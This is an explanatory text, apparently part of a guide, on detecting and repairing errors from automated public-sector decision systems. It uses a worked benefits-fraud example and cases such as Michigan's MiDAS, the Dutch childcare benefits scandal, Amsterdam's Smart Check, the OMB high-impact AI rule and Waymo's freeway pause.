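The agency could instead check every suspension without waiting for an appeal. Suppose an appeal takes an official two hours and a claimant six hours, and that 10% of fraudulent claimants appeal too. An automatic payslip check takes an official 20 minutes and a claimant half an hour, and it clears 95% of honest people, as before.

| | Appeals only | Automatic check of all 585 flags |
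|---|---|---|
| Honest people who get their benefit back | 40 | 470 |
| Honest people who do not | 455 | 25 |
| Staff hours | 118 | 195 |
| Hours spent by honest claimants | 300 | 248 |

The automatic check takes 77 more staff hours than appeals and helps 430 more people. It takes about 25 minutes of staff time for each person helped, compared with three hours under appeals. Relying on appeals takes fewer staff hours overall mainly because most of the people the agency has wronged never appeal. The automatic check still needs a fallback, such as a call to the employer, for claimants who do not send payslips. Otherwise, they will lose their benefit for failing to answer a letter.

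Relying on appeals is easier to defend when errors are rare, provided that the harm is small and people can easily notice it. If only 5 of the 585 suspensions were wrong, the automatic check would take at least 39 staff hours for each person it helped. Even if the agency checks every suspension, it still needs appeals for the 25 people whose payslips do not clear them.

Medicare Advantage combines the two approaches. If an insurer rejects a patient's appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in two other markets KFF examined, which have no such automatic step. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make insurers examine appeals more carefully, but other differences between the markets could also explain the gap. The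 agency could likewise send every rejected appeal to a tribunal, but this would help only people who had appealed.

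## Finding and repairing past errors

Most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, so an organisation that waits for appeals will leave most of its errors uncorrected. Organisations therefore have to look for errors themselves after launching a system and, when they find one, search for everyone else the same fault affected.

### Auditing unflagged claims as well as flagged ones

Handlers at the benefits agency investigate only flagged claims, so the agency learns nothing about the others unless it audits a random sample. If fraudsters started inventing employers and the system missed all 200 of these frauds, the agency would not learn of them without such an audit.

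| | At launch | After the new fraud appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 585 | 585 |
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Unflagged claims that are fraudulent | 10 | 210 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |

If the agency audits only flagged claims, it won't notice that the system now misses 70% of all fraud. A random audit of 500 unflagged claims would find about 11 fraudulent claims, whereas at launch it would usually have found one or none.

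The random recheck of confirmed and dropped flags can serve as the audit of flagged claims, provided that the auditor collects fresh evidence.

### Why the system's own results mislead later training

Providers often retrain a model on recent cases. If the provider counts every unflagged claim as honest, the new model will learn from the 210 missed frauds that claims with invented employers are honest. If a handler wrongly confirmed a flag against an honest person, the training data will label that person a fraudster.

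Investigations can also make a false pattern persist. In the earlier example, couriers and office workers committed fraud equally often, but investigators checked 400 couriers and only 100 office workers, so they found about 20 frauds among couriers and 5 among office workers. If the agency divides next year's 500 investigations in proportion to these results, it will again check 400 couriers and 100 office workers and find about the same number of frauds in each group. Every year, most fraud will seem to come from couriers.

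Randomly audited claims don't have this problem, because the system had no part in choosing them. The agency should record why it investigated each claim, so that the provider can tell random audits from investigations prompted by flags or tip-offs. If the agency audits 500 of the 9,415 unflagged claims, each audited claim should count about 19 times in training, because it represents about 19 unflagged claims.

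### Other signs that something is wrong

Audits take months, but software can detect a change in the inputs within days by comparing each week's claims with the test data, for example by the number of payments per month or the share of missing employers. It can also count the flags. If 10,000 claims arrive each month and the system normally flags 5.85% of them, the number of flags will nearly always fall between about 515 and 655 if only chance is at work, so a month with 800 flags needs an explanation.

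A change in the inputs does not necessarily mean that errors have increased. Errors can also increase while the inputs stay the same, for example when the government raises an income limit. The agency should therefore repeat its audit after every change in the rules.

Successful appeals and complaints help identify the causes of errors, but they are a poor measure of how many errors occur. The official who decides the cleaner's appeal should record the cause as "two months' wages in one payment", because an analyst can't identify it from "appeal allowed". Some faults never lead to an appeal, for example when a handler notices the doubled income and drops the flag. Staff should record these in an incident log, with the date the fault began, the date someone noticed it, the model version, the number of people it may have affected and the person responsible for the repair. Each entry should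 stay open until the repair is complete.

### From one error to every affected person

If the import fault that doubled the cleaner's income caused 60 of the 495 false positives, and 10% of those 60 people appealed, the agency has heard from six of them.

An organisation that finds a faulty data import should first stop further harm, before it knows how many people are affected. It should block the import, resume payments that may have stopped because of it, and pause collection of any related debts.

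Next, staff have to find the date the fault began. The cleaner objected in April, but the cause may be a software update from the previous autumn. Staff should check when the import, the model and the threshold last changed, and test progressively older records until they find a period without the fault.

The agency can then rerun the stored inputs through the corrected import and list every claim whose flag disappears. It should also list any claim that is still flagged but whose handler relied on the doubled figure. This search finds the other 54 people.

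A different official should decide each case again using independent evidence, such as payslips. If that evidence no longer exists, the agency should normally decide in the claimant's favour, because it made the accusation and was responsible for the delay.

The agency should write to all 60 people without waiting for them to complain. If a letter comes back, staff should try a phone number or look for a newer address.

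Other organisations may have acted on the wrong decision. For example, the tax office may have withheld a refund, or a debt collector may have opened a file. The agency has to contact each of them and check that they have reversed what they did. It cannot undo an eviction, but it can confirm in writing to the next landlord that the agency's error caused the arrears.

Finally, it should pay the missing benefit with interest automatically and offer a simple way to claim other losses.

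### Records that make repair possible

| Record | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Finding every decision that a faulty version influenced |
| Input values as they arrived, with source and date | Finding everyone with the same wrong entry |
| Score and flag | Checking which results change after the correction |
| Reviewer's name, action, evidence and times | Telling whether a person really examined the case |
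| Letters sent, delivery and replies | Finding people who never heard of the decision |
| Money stopped or collected, and organisations informed | Refunding exact sums and reversing other consequences |

The agency can reproduce the decision only if it keeps the original input, even after the tax office corrects its own record. The EU AI Act's minimum of six months of logs would not have been enough for Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings, which covered decisions that were almost four years old by the time the re-examination finished.

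### How MiDAS made fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Five people whom the agency had accused of fraud later sued the companies that worked on it. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in their case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked. MiDAS used fixed rules and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but its failures could occur with any system that makes decisions automatically.

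MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with what people had claimed. If it found a discrepancy, it issued a questionnaire, which people had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. If they didn't answer in time, the rules required a finding that they had intentionally deceived the agency, although the software had no way to establish intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the person indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

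Penalties could be four times the overpayment. For example, the agency demanded $7,095 from Patti Jo Cahoo, plus a penalty of $28,380. As in Robodebt, the agency averaged income, here by spreading wages evenly over weeks. One claimant's notice listed earnings of $733.45 for each of 13 weeks.

A consulting firm that advised the agency had recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions. The firm had also suggested averaging wages and making staff less reluctant to find fraud.

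### Why the notices failed

The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts and sent only a generic email asking people to check them. People who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to look. According to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years and in some cases failed to send a questionnaire at all.

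The agency mailed notices to old addresses. Michelle Davison gave it her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire that she says she never received, and it issued another fraud finding the next month. She says she learned of the accusation only when the agency seized her tax refund. She won a late appeal in 2017. Claimants were sometimes partly at fault, since Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But under the default rule, the agency found fraud even when a claimant had never received the notice, just as it would if the claimant had admitted guilt.

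Even people who received the fraud notices could find them hard to answer. Two different notices had the same title and form number, and the agency did not explain why it thought the person had acted intentionally. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could seize their tax refunds and wages. The notices did not mention that people could appeal late for good cause.

Case logs later helped show whether MiDAS or a staff member had made a decision. MiDAS recorded "batch" beside its own steps and a staff member's name beside the others. A state witness testified that an examiner had decided one claimant's case, but the log showed "batch" beside the decisive steps, which took place within seconds of each other, outside office hours. A staff member's name did not prove independent judgment, because staff could apply the same rules as the software.

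### What Michigan's re-examination found

There were warnings while MiDAS was running. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor later found judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept collecting the resulting debts. In January 2017, 17 months later, a federal judge ordered a halt to collection until staff had reviewed each case, Associated Press (2017) reported.

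The first, partial review of Michigan's unemployment fraud findings showed that 93% of those it covered were wrong, a figure from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) that people still quote. The full results, published in August 2017, cover every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed (Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

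| Original fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

People had appealed only 4,955 findings from this period. The review reversed about 44,000 others, which would have stood if the state had relied on appeals. Investigators' cases had a lower error rate, but they may have been different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped.

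Most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Some findings were reversed because evidence was missing. In a partial count from May 2017, 72% of reversals involved findings based on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not.

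### How long payment took

The state began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. Compensation for other harm took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval in January 2024. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) puts the payments in the first quarter of that year, more than ten years after the first automatic findings.

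More than 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to their lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. That is an average of less than $6,700 each. The re-examination had covered findings against 49,910 people. Far fewer shared the settlement, partly because a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court reduced the number who could claim. People also had to submit a form by April 2023, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023), which was a serious obstacle for those the agency had already failed to reach.

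### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. It used a risk-scoring model to select some applications for checks, but officials caused much of the harm afterwards, for example by stopping benefits without assessing each case individually.

The government's repair programme pays each recognised victim at least €30,000. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), gives figures for the end of 2025.

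| | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| How cases entered the review | The state reopened them | Parents applied by the end of 2023 |
| Assessments completed | 62,784 cases | 69,218 parents |
| Wrong findings or recognised victims | About 44,000 cases | 43,753 parents |
| Paid | $20.8 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 each to 43,301 parents |

The Dutch assessed each parent in two stages, a quick first check and then a full review that included the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents, a third of all the victims, were recognised as victims only after the full review, so the quick check alone would have left many errors uncorrected.

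A flat payment spares most people from proving each loss, but it does not cover the largest losses. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damages, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) explains that the committee originally handling them would have needed another ten to twenty years. The government has moved parents to two faster routes and aims to settle financially with everyone by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose the slower route, which is run by a foundation. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation was closing about 300 claims a month in September and needs to close at least 675. An organisation can reduce such delays by first refunding the sums it already knows about, then assessing only the remaining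 losses individually.

Poor records have also led to a dispute about who was a victim. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) recounts. If so, nearly half of the recognised victims should not have qualified. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, rejects this, arguing that the postal records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She has refused to repeat the assessments because doing so would be impractical and alarm parents, who may keep the money either way.

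Some of the worst consequences are the responsibility of other bodies, such as youth services, which placed some victims' children in care. The government promised to have those files re-examined, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for now. In December, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about a new ruling that holds the state liable for harm to one victim's children. If other courts agree, the state will have to assess and compensate many more people.

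## When not to deploy a system, and when to withdraw it

Michigan's software made automatic fraud findings for less than two years, but repairing the damage took much longer. An organisation can avoid a failure like this by deciding against a system before building or buying it, rejecting it after a pilot, or withdrawing it at any time after launch. Refusing is easiest at the start, because once a system has run for a few years, managers have budgeted for the savings and staff may no longer know how to do the work without it.

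### Four questions, asked three times

| | Before building | After a pilot | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use lawful? | Does a ban apply, and may the organisation make this decision at all? | Did staff stay within the permitted use? | Has the law or the use changed? |
| Can the available data predict the outcome? | Do the records contain what the outcome depends on? | How precise was the system on local cases? | Has drift made it worse? |
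| Can people detect and reverse errors? | Is there independent evidence to check against? | How many wrong outputs did reviewers catch? | Do audits find errors that nobody appealed? |
| Does it beat present practice? | How well do staff do now? | Which did better on the same cases? | What would the organisation lose by switching it off? |

If the use is unlawful, the organisation must not deploy the system, whatever the answers to the other questions. A poor answer to one of those questions may rule out only some uses of the output. For example, if nobody can check a fraud flag, the agency must not stop a payment because of it, but it could still use flags to decide who gets a leaflet about reporting income.

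Before it signs a contract, an agency should write down its answers to questions about whether using the system is justified, because afterwards it will be tempted to adjust the questions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) derives questions for this purpose from validity theory, which studies whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To answer them, designers must justify the predictive task as well as the data.

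### Uses that the EU AI Act bans

*Article 5* of the AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. They include inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The added bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

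Of the AI Act's bans, the one on social scoring matters most to a benefits agency. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, singling someone out for an extra inspection already counts as unfavourable treatment.

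Under the guidelines, for example, a welfare office much like the invented agency may not use a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social media to estimate the risk of fraud, because these have no apparent link to it. It may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit, so the agency can compare the cleaner's claim with her tax record but not with her holiday photographs. A score based on relevant data is still banned if its consequences are excessive. Human review does not lift the ban if the score still plays a sufficiently important role in the decision.

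Another ban covers using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, it does not apply to administrative offences, so whether it covers benefit fraud may depend on how national law classifies the fraud. The ban also exempts systems that support a person's assessment of verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

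The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a system that Article 5 does not prohibit can still break other laws. The guidelines mention that a Dutch court ruled the government's risk-scoring system SyRI unlawful in 2020, and that Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional.

### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2024) object to a whole class of lawful systems. These systems use machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, and organisations use the predictions to make decisions about that person. For example, a court might detain a defendant because software predicts a new offence. Wang and colleagues examined eight such systems in detail and concluded that the same seven objections applied to all of them.

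The first objection is that an accurate prediction may not reveal what to do. A defendant who is likely to miss a hearing might need a reminder or bus fare, and a risk score does not show whether jail would work better. Developers also tend to predict what they can measure, such as arrests or medical costs, rather than what the decision is about. The training data often come from another place or time. Much of what happens to people also depends on events that no record contains yet, such as the defendant's car breaking down months later.

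The remaining objections concern attempts to repair such a system. Technical adjustments do not remove the differences in performance between groups. Proper appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the system. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards, so the inputs become less informative. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system is justified, instead of leaving the people it affects to prove harm.

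The usual reply is that people make these predictions anyway. A judge who refuses to use a risk score still has to guess whether the defendant will return to court. A 2006 review of 56 years of research by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), found statistical prediction somewhat more accurate than clinicians' judgement. Another part of the reply is that software is easier to correct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an article titled "Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people". The health-cost algorithm supports this, since researchers reduced its bias by predicting illness instead of cost.

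Refusing a useful system also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If the Swedish breast-screening programme had rejected AI, radiologists would probably have found fewer cancers at screening. But that system looks for a disease that is already present, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out, whereas Wang and colleagues are concerned with predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made.

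The benefits agency's system is also easier to defend on this ground because it looks for fraud that has already happened, so the cleaner can prove it wrong with payslips. If the agency instead refused claims from people who seemed likely to cheat next year, those people would have no document to disprove the prediction.

The reply that "people err too" is most convincing when a prediction is unavoidable and tests show that the system improves it. It is much weaker when the organisation could do without the prediction. For example, a court can send every defendant a reminder, and an agency can choose claims to investigate at random. Accuracy comparisons also cover only the outcome that researchers measured, so they cannot answer the objection that researchers measured the wrong one. Nor does the reply remove the need for developers to supply evidence, because it is a claim about a particular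 group of staff, and someone has to test it.

### Whether the benefits agency should go ahead

After its pilot, the agency can work out whether suspending payments does more good than harm. The earlier calculation put the loss from a missed fraud at 1,000. Suppose that stopping a fraud is worth 2,000 because it also prevents later false claims, while a wrongful suspension still costs 1,000. The earlier formula then gives a break-even precision of 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 2,000), so more than one in three suspensions must be right for the benefits to exceed the harm.

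| Basis for suspending payment | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Precision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 90 | 495 | 15% | −315,000 |
| The flag, approved by the weak reviewer | 86 | 347 | 20% | −175,000 |
| The flag, confirmed with payslips | 81 | 25 | 77% | +137,000 |

The weak reviewer is the handler who rejects only 30% of false flags. Only the payslip check passes. The same two options would fail with the earlier value of 1,000 instead of 2,000, which would make the limit one half.

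The system has to do better than the agency's current method, not just produce a positive net value. The payslip checks and the delay they cause cost about 45,000, which reduces the system's net value to 92,000. Suppose investigators currently follow up 200 tip-offs a year, of which 60 concern real fraud. With the same payslip check, they stop 54 frauds and wrongly suspend 7 people, for a net value of about 80,000. If the 10,000 claims are also a year's work, the system is only 12,000 better. A licence fee of 40,000 would make it a bad purchase, unless it finds frauds that tip-offs miss and the agency uses both.

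### Harms that the sum leaves out

The calculation leaves out the harm to honest people who keep their benefit but have to prove their innocence. At the earlier figure of 20 per request, the harm from asking 495 of them for payslips is about 10,000, compared with about 3,000 for the 140 honest people named in tip-offs. Including this harm alone removes more than half of the system's advantage.

It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The agency keeps the money it saves, while 25 honest claimants go without money they are due. The total would be the same if most of the 25 were couriers, even though the agency may then have discriminated unlawfully. The 1,000 is also an average of losses that differ in severity. One tenant might borrow from a sister for two weeks, while another might be evicted, and a later payment would not reverse the eviction.

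Some harm never appears in the agency's records. For example, people entitled to a benefit may not claim it because a neighbour was accused of fraud. The sum also treats errors as independent, but a single faulty rule can affect everyone at once, as it did under Robodebt.

The agency could assign a number to each of these harms, but the numbers would be guesses, and some people would object to trading a right not to be discriminated against for savings of any size. Treating the break-even precision as a minimum is safer. The agency has good reason to refuse a system that falls below it, and could still refuse one that meets it because of these harms or the objection about rights.

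### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam decided not to deploy Smart Check, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after a pilot. The city had been trying to build a fair system since 2021. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model was trained on historical data and used 15 data points to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. An employee then checked those applications. The city said in advance that it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for its residents.

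Early tests revealed bias, so the city revised the model. It then piloted Smart Check on live applications, but some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The pilot showed that the system was neither fair nor effective, and the city scrapped it.

Either finding could have justified the decision. A system that is no better at finding errors wrongly sends people to investigators without benefiting the city. If Smart Check had been effective but biased, the choice would have been harder, because measures of fairness can conflict.

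Amsterdam followed emerging good practice and invested a great deal of time and money, which suggests that biased algorithms can be hard to fix even with care, although this is only one system in one city. The city must still choose which applications to investigate, and its employees may have biases that nobody has measured as closely.

### The US rule on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told US federal agencies to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI within a year or "safely discontinue" it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and agencies can obtain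 waivers.

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet risk management requirements for high-impact AI uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Five departments had neither replied nor published an update, including Justice and Homeland Security, which uses a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement.

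The rule remained in effect in autumn 2026, but agencies largely decide for themselves whether it applies. In August the Office of Personnel Management advised that most AI used to evaluate applicants for federal jobs is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic, the justification for the decision comes from that official. OMB's memo allows for this reasoning but also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The advice assumes that the review is independent in practice, but in the European Commission's experiment, recruiters often disagreed with a biased AI and still passed on part of its bias.

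The Small Business Administration had a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), and the agency accepted the recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. A rule that depends on this classification works only if someone outside the project can overrule it.

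### Waymo's freeway pause

Switching a system off completely is not always necessary. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports a separate incident in which a car tried to pass a police traffic break.

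The order covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). The cars still carry passengers on city streets. Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*).

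Narrowing the use was possible here because the failures occurred in an easily defined setting that the company can keep its cars out of. An organisation that does not know why its system fails cannot tell where it is safe to keep using it. Narrowing the use also requires separate evidence that the system works in the remaining conditions.

Lifting a restriction can be risky. Waymo faced a restriction and took corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but its cars then entered construction zones again. The new restriction stays in place until the company shows that its correction works.

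The benefits agency could narrow its system in two ways. It could stop scoring food couriers, which would remove 158 of the 495 false positives, and investigate a random sample of their claims instead. Or it could keep scoring everyone but use flags only to request payslips, never to suspend a payment. The second option is better if the system fails for many kinds of claimant, because the agency would not need to identify them in advance.

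### Stop conditions and the person who applies them

Managers who have paid for a system usually find a reason to keep it running longer. The agency should therefore decide before launch which results would make it stop, and exactly what it would stop.

| Measure | Limit | What the agency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Precision after the payslip check, in an audit of 100 confirmed flags | Below 45% | Suspensions that start from a flag |
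| False positive rate for couriers | More than twice the rate for others | Scoring couriers |
| Flags in a month with 10,000 claims | More than 655 | Acting on that month's flags until staff find the cause |
| Flags still unreviewed on payday | Any | Nothing is suspended, and those claimants are paid |
| A ruling that the use is unlawful | Any | The whole system |

The first limit is above the break-even point of one third because an audit checks only a sample. If 42 of 100 confirmed flags are right, the true precision could be from about 33% to 52%. The second limit would apply from the first day. The system wrongly flags honest couriers more than five times as often as other honest claimants, so the agency should launch it without scoring couriers, if it launches it at all.

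Each condition also has to cover the consequences of past outputs. Otherwise, the agency may keep collecting debts based on findings it has stopped making, as Michigan did.

One named official should have the power to apply these conditions without needing permission, with a deputy to act when the official is away. OMB encourages agencies to give responsibility for AI risks to officials who answer for the programme's results. Such officials know the work well, but the head of a fraud unit whose savings depend on the system has a strong reason to keep it running. The benefits agency would do better to choose someone outside the unit, give that person the audit results directly, and require a written explanation whenever the system stays on after a limit is crossed. The same official should decide when to restart the system, based on evidence from fresh claims.

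The official also needs a working way to turn the system off and staff who can manage without it. The agency can test both by turning the system off for a day each year and having the handlers process that day's claims themselves.
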